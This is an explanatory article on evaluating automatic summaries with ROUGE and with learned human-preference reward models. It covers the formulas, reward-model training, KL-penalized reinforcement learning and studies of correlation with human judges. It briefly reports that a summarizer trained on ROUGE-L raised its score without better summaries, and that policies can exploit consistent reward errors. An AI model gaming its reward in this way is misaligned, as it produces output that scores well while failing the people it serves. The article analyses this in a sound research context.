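# ROUGE and learned human-preference rewards in automatic summarization

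## What ROUGE computes and what a learned reward computes

Automatic summarization produces a short text that keeps the important information of a longer one. An extractive summarizer copies passages, usually whole sentences, from the source. An abstractive summarizer writes new sentences, as people mostly do, so it can paraphrase and condense but can also get the facts wrong. Most research was still extractive when *Text Summarization Techniques* (Allahyari, Pouriyeh and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the field. By then, neural networks that take in one text and generate another were making the abstractive approach workable, though *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) listed factual errors and repetition among the common faults of abstractive systems.

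Researchers need to score summaries to show that a new summarizer beats an old one, and some training methods require a score for every summary the program writes. Human judges are slow and expensive, so since 2004 researchers have usually used ROUGE instead, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a human-written summary of the same text (the reference summary). Starting in 2019, several groups collected people's ratings of summaries, or choices between summaries, trained a model to predict them, and used the model's score where earlier work had used ROUGE.

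### The ROUGE formulas

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced the scores as a software package for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words: single words for ROUGE-1, pairs of neighbouring words for ROUGE-2. Let $M_n$ be the number of n-grams that the candidate summary and the reference have in common, $R_n$ the number in the reference and $C_n$ the number in the candidate. An n-gram that occurs several times counts as often as it occurs in both texts. Then

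$$\text{recall} = \frac{M_n}{R_n}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{M_n}{C_n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2M_n}{R_n + C_n}.$$

Recall is the share of the reference that appears in the candidate, and precision is the share of the candidate that appears in the reference. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Lin's worked examples use recall, which made sense for evaluation tasks that set a summary length, such as 10 or 100 words. Without a length limit, a program can raise its recall by writing more. See and colleagues, like many later researchers, report F1.

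ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, the reference $m$ words and the candidate $k$ words, recall is $L/m$, precision is $L/k$ and F1 is $2L/(m+k)$. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share the words "police", "the" and "gunman" and the word pair "the gunman" with the reference, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give both the same score. ROUGE-L gives the first a recall of 3/4 and the second 2/4, because only the first has "police" before "the gunman", as in the reference.

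Word order helps less in other cases. Suppose the reference is "the dog bit the man". Candidate A is "the man bit the dog", which reverses the facts. Candidate B is "a man was bitten by his dog", which has the biter and the bitten the right way round. Their F1 scores are:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the man bit the dog" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| B: "a man was bitten by his dog" | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

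Candidate A uses exactly the five words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is perfect. Three of its four word pairs ("the man", "bit the", "the dog") also occur in the reference, so its ROUGE-2 is 0.75. The longest common subsequence is "the … bit … the", three words out of five, so its ROUGE-L is 0.6. Candidate B has seven words and shares only "man" and "dog" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is $2 \times 2/(5+7) = 0.33$. It shares no word pairs with the reference. The two shared words appear in the opposite order, so the longest common subsequence is a single word and ROUGE-L is $2/12$, or 0.17.

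Lin's package has options that reduce some of these effects, but no setting scores the correct sentence, B, above A. Stemming strips word endings so that "killed" matches "kill", but it doesn't help with irregular forms like "bitten". Another option drops very common words such as "the" and "by". Without them, A and B tie on ROUGE-2 (both 0) and ROUGE-L (both 0.33), and A still scores higher on ROUGE-1, by 1.00 to 0.67.

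A five-word sentence is an extreme case. In a fifty-word summary, overlap gives at least a rough idea of whether the candidate covers the same people and events as the reference. A second reference containing "bitten" would also help candidate B, but *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports that most large summarization datasets have only one reference per document.

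### Scoring without a reference

ROUGE is a reference-based metric, so it cannot be computed without a reference. It does not use the source document. If the reference leaves out an important fact that the candidate includes, the candidate's precision falls.

A reference-free metric takes only the source document and the candidate summary as inputs. Böhm and colleagues built their learned score this way. They needed human ratings of summaries to train the model, but the trained model could score summaries of any article, even one without a reference summary.

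A model with access to the source can in principle detect when a summary reverses who did what to whom. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested almost exactly this by swapping the roles of the people in reference summaries of Reddit posts and checking whether the learned score was higher for the original or the swapped version. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the original higher in 92.9% of cases, and one with 6.7 billion parameters did so in 97.2%. The errors were edits to otherwise good summaries, so these figures do not carry over to every factual error a summarizer might make, but they do show that the learned score is sensitive to a kind of mistake that barely changes a count of matching words.

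A summary score can be used as a metric or as a reward. A metric compares systems. Researchers mostly use automatic metrics to argue that one summarizer is better than another, according to *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022). A reward steers training, so that the summarizer learns to produce more of whatever scores well. ROUGE has been used for both, but the two uses have different requirements. Böhm and colleagues, who set out to learn a good reward, warned that it need not be a good evaluation metric. An evaluation metric should rank summaries correctly at every level of quality, and should work for extractive and abstractive summaries and for different genres. A reward can be specific to one task, and its most important requirement is to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones.

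### Learning a score from choices

A reward model learns from human ratings or choices to give a summary $y$ of a document $x$ a single numerical score, $r(x, y)$. Researchers use this score to train a summarizer or to select among its outputs. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already summarize and added a final layer that outputs the score.

Each training example was a pair of summaries of the same post, from which a labeler (a person paid to compare summaries) picked the better one. The data contained no scores, so the model has to learn them from these choices. This relies on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring summary 1 to summary 2 is the logistic function $\sigma$ of summary 1's score minus summary 2's.

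$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two summaries have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring summary's chance rises to about 73% with a lead of 1, 88% with a lead of 2 and 95% with a lead of 3. Scores of 2.5 and 1.5 give the same prediction as scores of 10.5 and 9.5, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries in the dataset average 0.

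Training adjusts the model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The loss, which training tries to bring down, is the average over all comparisons of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the chosen summary scores 1 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 1.31 if the chosen summary scores 1 lower. Training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the rejected summary, which is 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 in these three cases. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly with high confidence therefore hardly change it.

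A labeler's choice doesn't show how much better the chosen summary was. The reward model learns the size of the difference from how often labelers disagree. If labelers comparing similar pairs choose the first summary 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model scores that summary 1 point higher, and if they split evenly, it is lowest when the scores are equal.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a variant that showed labelers four texts at a time, because reading the source takes the most effort and one reading could then serve for more options. The probability that a labeler picks text $b$ becomes $e^{r(x,y_b)} / \sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}$, which reduces to the formula above when there are two options. (The paper prints the resulting loss without its minus sign.) They asked for choices rather than scores because people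 in early trials found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that choices were almost as informative.

Böhm and colleagues had human ratings of five summaries for each of 500 news articles, and they tried two ways of learning from these ratings. The first was ordinary regression, which minimizes the squared difference between the model's score and the human rating. The second turned the ratings into comparisons. Each article's five summaries make ten pairs, and the higher-rated summary in a pair counts as the winner. They dropped pairs with equal ratings and applied the same pairwise loss as before to the rest.

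### Correlation across systems and within a document

The claim that any of these scores "agrees with human judges" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement about ROUGE comes from that ambiguity. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) distinguishes two ways to calculate agreement. Both start with a set of summarizers that have each summarized the same documents, and with a human score and a metric score for every summary.

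For the system-level correlation, one first averages each summarizer's scores over all documents, and then correlates the metric's averages with the human averages. It measures how well the metric orders whole summarizers. For the summary-level correlation, one takes a single document, correlates the metric's scores of the competing summaries with the human scores, repeats this for every document, and averages the results. It measures how well the metric orders individual summaries of the same text. With $m_{ij}$ and $h_{ij}$ for the metric's and the human score of system $i$ on document $j$, and $D$ documents,

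$$r_{\text{system}} = \underset{i}{\text{corr}}\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_j m_{ij},\ \frac{1}{D}\sum_j h_{ij}\right), \qquad r_{\text{summary}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_j \underset{i}{\text{corr}}\left(m_{ij},\ h_{ij}\right).$$

The two can differ completely. In the invented example below, three systems summarize three documents. The first number in each cell is a human rating from 1 to 7, and the second is a metric's score out of 100. The bottom row shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when they are reversed.

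| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 6 / 56 | 5 / 30 | 4 / 34 | 5 / 40 |
| System B | 4 / 35 | 3 / 34 | 5 / 36 | 4 / 35 |
| System C | 2 / 14 | 4 / 37 | 3 / 39 | 3 / 30 |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The metric's average scores rank the systems in the same order as the average human ratings, with A first, B second and C third, and the system-level correlation is 1. The summary-level correlation is the mean of 1.0, −0.5 and −0.5, which is 0. The metric orders the summaries of document 1 correctly and with large gaps, which dominate the averages. On documents 2 and 3 it ranks system C first, though people rated C second on one and last on the other.

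Pairwise agreement measures the same thing as the summary-level correlation, but more simply. It is the share of pairs of summaries of the same document in which the metric gives a higher score to the summary a person preferred. Each document in the table has three pairs. The metric agrees with people on all three for document 1 and on one for each of the other two documents, which makes five pairs out of nine, or 56%. Random guessing would give 50%. The practical ceiling is well below 100%, because people disagree with each other. When Ziegler and his co-authors picked the best of four summaries of the same Reddit post, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

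Papers use these terms differently. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls the per-document average "sample-level" and uses "summary-level" for pooling the summaries of all documents into one list. For the table above, pooling gives a rank correlation of 0.40, while averaging by document gives 0. Below, "summary-level" means the average over documents.

In 2004, Lin reported system-level correlations for ROUGE, computed from each summarizer's average scores. System-level correlation is the right test for ranking summarizers, because a metric can misjudge many individual summaries and still rank systems well, as long as its errors cancel over a few hundred documents.

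Training depends on how well the reward works at the summary level, because the summarizer writes a summary of one document, the reward scores it, and the summarizer shifts toward or away from it. If the metric in the table were the reward, training on document 2 would move the summarizer toward C's summary, which scored 37, and away from A's, which scored 30 and which people liked best. Böhm and colleagues argue on these grounds that ROUGE "severely misleads" summarizers that train on it. That claim is somewhat stronger than a low correlation alone can support, because training averages over many documents, so random errors mostly slow it down. Consistent errors, such as favoring summaries that reuse the reference's phrasing, are more serious because the summarizer can learn to exploit them.

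### The two datasets

Most of the experiments use one or both of two text datasets. CNN/DailyMail consists of online news articles with bullet-point summaries (*Abstractive Document Summarization without Parallel Data*, 2019) that serve as references. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs, with an average of 781 tokens (words or pieces of words) per article and 56 per summary.

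The TL;DR dataset (short for "too long; didn't read") contains about 3 million Reddit posts, each summarized by the person who wrote it. Stiennon and colleagues cut it to 123,169 posts, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that differences in length would distort the comparisons less.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" trained its models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, because news articles are too easy to summarize by copying. Journalists put the main facts first, so an article's first three sentences, a baseline called lead-3, already make a strong summary. The paper's labelers even preferred lead-3 to the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries. Simple copying of this kind did poorly on Reddit posts.

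### Training on a score

The standard way to train a summarizer is to have it imitate reference summaries. At each position, the program assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word in the reference. Researchers call the result a supervised baseline when they compare other methods with it. Stiennon and colleagues object that the imitation objective does not distinguish between important errors, such as an invented fact, and unimportant ones, such as a different synonym.

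Reinforcement learning trains on the score of a finished summary. The summarizer, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible summaries $y$ of a document $x$. Training draws summaries from it, scores them, and changes the policy so that summaries with high scores become more likely. The aim is to maximize the average score of what the policy writes:

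$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy receives a reward only once the summary is complete, so a 40-token summary gets one score for 40 separate decisions. A second network, the value function, therefore learns to estimate the final score from the unfinished text. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses this estimate to assess which decisions turned out better than expected. PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update.

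Left alone, this procedure finds whatever scores highest, including text that no labeler ever saw and on which the reward model's score means little. The experiments of 2019 and 2020 at OpenAI, by Ziegler and colleagues and then by Stiennon and colleagues, guard against this with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, the reward that the algorithm maximizes is

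$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The fraction measures how much more likely the summary has become since training began. If it is 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3. The average of the logarithm over the summaries that the policy writes is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$, which measures how far the output distribution has moved and gives the KL penalty its name. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent in their experiments on writing style, where labelers judged only the style.

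How much the number $\beta$ matters is easiest to see from the policy that would maximize $R$ exactly. It has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the starting policy assigns two summaries equal probability and one scores 1 point higher, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.5$ produces the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000, so if the reward model ranks the two wrongly, the optimal policy almost always produces the worse summary instead of the better one. Real training stops short of this optimum, so experimenters also measure the KL divergence to see how far a policy has moved from the starting policy. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a preset KL divergence.

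Another procedure, best-of-N, takes less compute. It leaves the policy unchanged, samples N summaries and keeps the highest-scoring one. ROUGE can replace $r$ in either procedure if someone has written a reference summary for each document.

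## How well ROUGE agrees with human judges

ROUGE became the standard metric after Lin showed in 2004 that it ranked summarizers much as human judges did, with correlations of up to 0.99. Researchers who repeated the test from 2019 on, with newer systems and other judges, found correlations ranging from 0.73 to below 0.

### Lin's test on the DUC tasks

Lin used data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly evaluation in which research groups ran their summarizers on the same news documents. In some tasks, the systems summarized one article in about 10 or 100 words. In others, they summarized several related articles in 10 to 400 words. Each task had 6 to 18 systems, including one or two simple baselines.

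The human scores measured coverage. A judge went through one human-written summary sentence by sentence or clause by clause and estimated how much of its content also appeared in the system's summary. The table gives the system-level Pearson correlations between coverage and ROUGE. A Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. The ROUGE scores use one reference, with no stemming and no removal of common words.

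| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
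| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

ROUGE-2 does worse on the 10-word summaries, probably because ten words contain only nine word pairs. The multi-article correlations are lower throughout. For 2001, the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L correlations do not exceed 0.53, the threshold for significance at the 95% level with 14 systems. Dropping common words raised that ROUGE-1 correlation from 0.48 to 0.86. On the 2003 multi-article data, using four references instead of one raised the ROUGE-2 correlation from 0.69 to 0.79. Lin suspected that about 30 judged summaries per system were too few for stable results, and he left achieving high correlation on multi-article tasks as an open problem.

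Several things about this test favored ROUGE. The judges checked each summary against a human-written one, as ROUGE does, though they compared meanings rather than words. A summary lost no coverage points for clumsy writing or an invented fact, as long as it contained the reference's content. The test also used only averages over many summaries. Lin's slides for the 2004 workshop list error analysis of single summaries as ongoing work.

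The systems were also weaker than later ones. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) cites Maxime Peyrard's finding that most of the summaries people had rated for the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), a later series of similar tasks, were worse than what systems were producing by 2019.

A high correlation is easier to get when the systems differ widely in quality. Suppose four systems have average ROUGE-1 scores of 30, 31, 30 and 31 and human scores of 4, 4, 5 and 5. The correlation is 0, so ROUGE is useless for choosing among them. Add one bad system with a ROUGE-1 of 10 and a human score of 1, and the correlation over all five is 0.95. Lin's paper does not list the scores of individual systems, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 0.99 correlation comes from large differences in quality between systems.

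### Thirteen neural systems in 2019

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in *Neural Text Summarization* on the kind of system researchers were by then using ROUGE to evaluate. They took the outputs of 13 neural summarizers, ten abstractive and three extractive, for 100 randomly chosen CNN/DailyMail articles. Five people rated each summary on relevance (whether it selects the important content), consistency (whether its facts match the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and coherence (how well the sentences fit together). The raters represented "an average English-speaker" rather than an expert.

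The study gives two kinds of correlation. For Pearson's, the researchers pooled the individual summaries of all systems. Kendall's compares rankings, and equals the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A Kendall correlation of 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.3 means that the rankings agree on 65% of pairs. These are the figures for ROUGE-1 and relevance, by number of references:

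| | Pearson: 1 | 5 | 10 | Kendall: 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 systems | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10 abstractive | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 3 extractive | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The results are similar for ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and the other three qualities, and no Pearson correlation in the study is above 0.17. Kryściński and colleagues call the Kendall correlations weak overall and moderate for extractive systems. They were surprised that using more reference summaries mostly lowered the correlations, the opposite of what Lin had found.

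The moderate result for extractive systems comes from only three systems, whose ROUGE-1 scores on the full test set lie between 41.3 and 41.6. If there are no ties, two rankings of three systems can only have a Kendall correlation of −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. A value of 0.45 must therefore be an average, presumably over the 100 articles, which would make the Kendall columns summary-level correlations.

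The weak correlation is only partly due to ROUGE. All 13 systems score between 39.5 and 41.6 on ROUGE-1, so the comparison lacks bad systems, which would have raised the correlation. Pooling scores across articles also adds noise. When a reference reuses the article's wording, every system that copies gets a high ROUGE score on that article, whether or not raters like the summaries.

A single reference is also a poor guide to what a summary should contain. People disagree about what is important, so a good summary can share little with the reference. In another experiment, Kryściński and colleagues asked people to summarize 100 articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, of which at least three people marked only 0.6 on average. When the instructions named three questions that the summary had to answer, the figure rose to 1.4.

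ROUGE misses factual errors, which were common. The researchers checked 200 abstractive summaries by hand and found that 60 contradicted the article or included information that wasn't in it.

### Experts against crowd workers

In *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues collected ratings of the summaries that 16 neural systems produced for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The judges were five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts who had written about summarization. They rated the same four qualities as in the 2019 study, each from 1 to 5.

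The correlation between crowd workers' and experts' ratings was close to 0 when each summary's ratings were averaged within each group. One summary ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but a full 5 for consistency, since its facts were right. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency. The crowd workers' ratings were similar across all four qualities, which suggests that they mostly recorded an overall impression.

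The experts agreed with each other more than the crowd workers did, but only after a second round. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.49 among the crowd workers and initially 0.41 among the experts. The experts then reviewed scores that differed by more than two points, and their alpha rose to 0.71. They could see each other's scores during this review, so 0.71 overstates how well they would agree independently.

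This weakens the 2019 result. If ratings by non-experts say little about what experts would think, a metric can correlate badly with them and still be of use. For their own comparison of metrics, Fabbri and colleagues therefore used only the expert ratings. They computed system-level Kendall correlations and gave the metrics that need references eleven per article, the original and ten more:

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
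|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms and word stems) | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore (compares words by vectors from a language model) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-1 puts about 71% of system pairs in the same order as the experts do for relevance, and about 63% for coherence. ROUGE-L is close to chance on coherence, at 54%. For example, the system Bottom-Up has a higher ROUGE-L than lead-3 (38.2 versus 36.1), but the experts rated it lower for coherence (2.73 versus 4.16). Another system, Fast-abs-rl, scored 38.1 on ROUGE-L and 2.38 on coherence. Its training used ROUGE-L as a reward, which can raise the score without improving the summaries.

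The correlations with consistency look surprisingly good for a metric that ignores the source article. Copying may explain them. The last row of the table gives the average length of the passages that a system copies from the article. This measure needs no reference, yet it matches the experts' ranking on consistency better than ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L. Copied sentences rarely contain factual errors, and the extractive systems scored at least 4.97 out of 5 for consistency. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that ROUGE benefits because most neural systems copy heavily. If so, its correlation with consistency could disappear among systems that all paraphrase freely.

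### Counting facts from the reference

Bhandari and colleagues returned to a DUC-style human score, applying it to 25 neural systems (11 extractive and 14 abstractive) on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles of varying difficulty. They split each reference into short facts, 10.5 on average, and four crowd workers marked which facts a reader could infer from each system's summary.

One reference summary reported Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto in the Champions League, and the researchers split it into 13 facts. The summary by BART, an abstractive system, contained 7 of them, including the score and Thomas Müller's 27th goal in the competition, but not that Bayern had reached the semi-finals. It is easier to judge whether a summary contains a fact than whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 for relevance. After the researchers removed the least reliable worker on each article, agreement reached an alpha of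 0.66 without a second round.

ROUGE-2 matched these scores better than the seven other metrics did when ranking systems. The other metrics included newer ones like BERTScore and MoverScore, which compare meanings through vectors. ROUGE-2's lead was statistically significant for the abstractive systems and for all 25 systems together, but not for the extractive ones. However, a metric's success on one dataset is weak evidence of how it will do on another. On TAC data from 2008 and 2009, MoverScore and an older metric called JS-2 did best. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L correlated negatively with the human scores for individual summaries in the 2009 data.

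The researchers then kept only the systems with the highest human scores and made this group smaller and smaller. Rankel and colleagues had reported in 2013 that the correlation of ROUGE on TAC data fell when they looked only at the best systems, and the new results partly confirm it:

| Systems | As only the best remain |
|---|---|
| TAC 2008 | the correlation falls and turns negative |
| TAC 2009 | ROUGE-2 is negative for any group smaller than 50 |
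| CNN/DailyMail, abstractive only | ROUGE-2 stays high |
| CNN/DailyMail, extractive only | ROUGE improves |
| CNN/DailyMail, both kinds | all metrics fall, some below zero |

ROUGE can therefore rank strong systems of one kind, but it fails when copying and rewriting systems are ranked against each other. This may be because a sentence copied from the article tends to share more wording with the reference than a paraphrase does, though the study does not test this explanation. Some groups contain few systems, and Bhandari and colleagues did not test these trends for significance.

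They also found an exception to the rule that metrics compare systems better than they compare summaries. For extractive systems on CNN/DailyMail, most metrics compared summaries better. MoverScore's correlation with human judgments was 0.05 across systems and 0.74 across summaries of the same article. This can happen when all systems are about equally good on average. Their ranking is then mostly noise, although their summaries of any one article still differ a lot in how many facts they cover.

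### When two systems are close

Researchers mostly use ROUGE to compare a new system with the best earlier one, and the new system usually scores only slightly higher. Deutsch, Dror and Roth surveyed recent conference papers for *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* and found an average reported gain on CNN/DailyMail of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They proposed two corrections to the usual calculation of correlation with human judgments, so that it would test ROUGE on such comparisons.

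Their first correction concerns the number of documents. The studies of 2020 calculated each system's ROUGE score on the same 100 articles that people had judged. Published ROUGE scores are averages over all 11,490 test articles. A score from 100 articles depends a good deal on which articles they are. If one draws 100 articles at random twice, the two resulting rankings by an automatic metric typically have a Kendall correlation of only 0.6 to 0.8. With the whole test set it is nearly 1. The corrected formula keeps the human average on the judged articles and takes the metric's average over the whole test set:

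$$r_{\text{system}} = \underset{i}{\text{corr}}\left(\frac{1}{D_{\text{test}}}\sum_{j=1}^{D_{\text{test}}} m_{ij},\ \frac{1}{D_{\text{judged}}}\sum_{j=1}^{D_{\text{judged}}} h_{ij}\right)$$

Here $D_{\text{test}}$ is 11,490 and $D_{\text{judged}}$ is 100, and the other symbols are as before. This change makes the estimate more precise without biasing it. Under the old calculation, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2 on the SummEval ratings ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which rules out very little. The correction narrowed the intervals by 51% on average for SummEval and by 16% for Bhandari's data. The human rankings remain unstable because they still come from only 100 articles.

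The second correction concerns which pairs of systems to count. Kendall's correlation normally counts all of them, including pairs where one system is obviously better. By ROUGE, Bhandari's 25 systems fall into a low, a middle and a high group about 5 points apart. Deutsch, Dror and Roth recalculated the correlation from only those pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores differ by at most 0.5:

| Human scores | All pairs | At most 0.5 ROUGE-1 apart |
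|---|---|---|
| SummEval, relevance | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Bhandari's data, facts covered | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The share of system pairs that ROUGE and human judges rank in the same order falls from about 73% to 54% on SummEval, and from about 87% to 50%, or chance, on Bhandari's data, when only close pairs are counted. A metric can agree well with judges overall and still do no better than chance on close pairs. For example, if it correctly ranks 95% of 80 distant pairs and half of 20 close ones, it is right on 86 of the 100 pairs, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.72.

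The near-zero figures are quite uncertain, because only about a fifth of the pairs on SummEval, some 24 among 16 systems, are this close, and the human ranking of such pairs is itself unreliable. If 100 judged articles are too few to show which of two similar systems is better, even a perfect metric would disagree with the human ranking about half the time. Deutsch, Dror and Roth acknowledge this and recommend that future studies have judges compare similar systems directly. BERTScore's correlation was 0.42 on the fifth of SummEval pairs closest by its own scores, against 0.77 on all pairs. This suggests that the human ratings contain some information about close systems, though the pairs closest by BERTScore are not necessarily the closest by ROUGE.

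These results also provide the best defence of ROUGE. When two systems are 5 to 10 ROUGE points apart, the higher-scoring one is generally better, and most of the positive correlation comes from such pairs. Deutsch, Dror and Roth therefore argue that steady gains in ROUGE over several years probably do mean better summarizers, even if many of the individual gains are not real. A researcher can use ROUGE to discard clearly bad systems, but needs human judgments to show that a new system scoring half a point above the previous best is better.

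### Whether "ROUGE correlates poorly" is true

Papers on summarization often claim that ROUGE correlates poorly with human judgment. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metrics for generated text, finds that many studies report no correlation or inconsistent ones. It also notes that the studies use different tasks, datasets, correlation measures and human judgments, which makes their numbers hard to compare. The claim needs at least three qualifications, about the judges, the systems being compared and the level at which correlation is measured.

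ROUGE agrees best with human judges when they check a summary for the content of a reference, as they did for Lin and for Bhandari and colleagues. It agrees less well when they compare the summary with the article and rate its quality. For ROUGE-1 on the same news dataset, the corrected correlation over all pairs is 0.73 for facts covered and 0.45 for relevance. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different sets of systems, but the gap fits what ROUGE measures. Overlap with a reference is a fair stand-in for covering the reference's content, but it predicts quality only as far as the reference is itself a good summary, and references in CNN/DailyMail often are not. The low correlations of 2019 come from a third kind of test, in which non-experts rate summaries on a scale, so they are weak evidence against ROUGE.

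The claim is false when systems differ widely in quality. It is probably true for the small gaps that most papers report, though the evidence comes from few pairs of systems. It is also true for the best systems in a mixed group of extractive and abstractive ones.

Agreement also depends on whether it is measured across systems or across individual summaries, even with the same human ratings. On SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues found system-level Kendall correlations for ROUGE-1 of 0.52 with fluency and 0.41 with relevance. In *AllSummedUp*, Herserant and Guigue (2025) compared metrics on the 1,600 individual summaries and found Spearman correlations of 0.08 and 0.30. Spearman's correlation is usually larger than Kendall's on the same data, so the real drop is probably bigger than the difference between these figures. Agreement is not always lower at the summary level, however, as Bhandari's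 results for extractive systems show. Böhm and colleagues and the OpenAI researchers, who wanted a score for training, measured agreement at the summary level.

### Summaries by language models, and language models as judges

The summaries in SummEval and Bhandari's data predate today's large language models. *References Matter* (2025) compares the SummEval ratings with ratings of language-model summaries in a dataset called GUMSum. For individual summaries, correlations between reference-based metrics and human ratings were weak or absent on both datasets, and generally lower on GUMSum. The study links this to Peyrard's finding that correlations fall as summaries get better. The best metric varied with the quality people were rating and the number of references.

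In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 automatic metrics, along with language models as judges, on seven datasets from five domains, including scientific, government and legal texts of up to 27,000 words. ROUGE and BLEU, a similar overlap score from machine translation, had weak or negative correlations with people's ratings of more than 1,500 summaries. Language models that rated each summary from 1 to 5, given the source document, agreed with people much better, especially on writing quality.

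Herserant and Guigue were less reassuring about language models as judges. They reran published metrics on SummEval to see whether the reported correlations held. These included G-Eval, which prompts a language model to rate a summary, and UniEval, a smaller model that scores a summary by answering yes/no questions about it. They ran G-Eval with two open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, instead of GPT-4, which the original work used. The table gives the Spearman correlations they found and the computing time for the whole dataset on one graphics processor. The time for ROUGE includes all its variants.

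| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 11 seconds |
| UniEval | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 5 minutes |
| G-Eval, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.52 | 4.4 hours |
| G-Eval, Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.48 | 17.7 hours |

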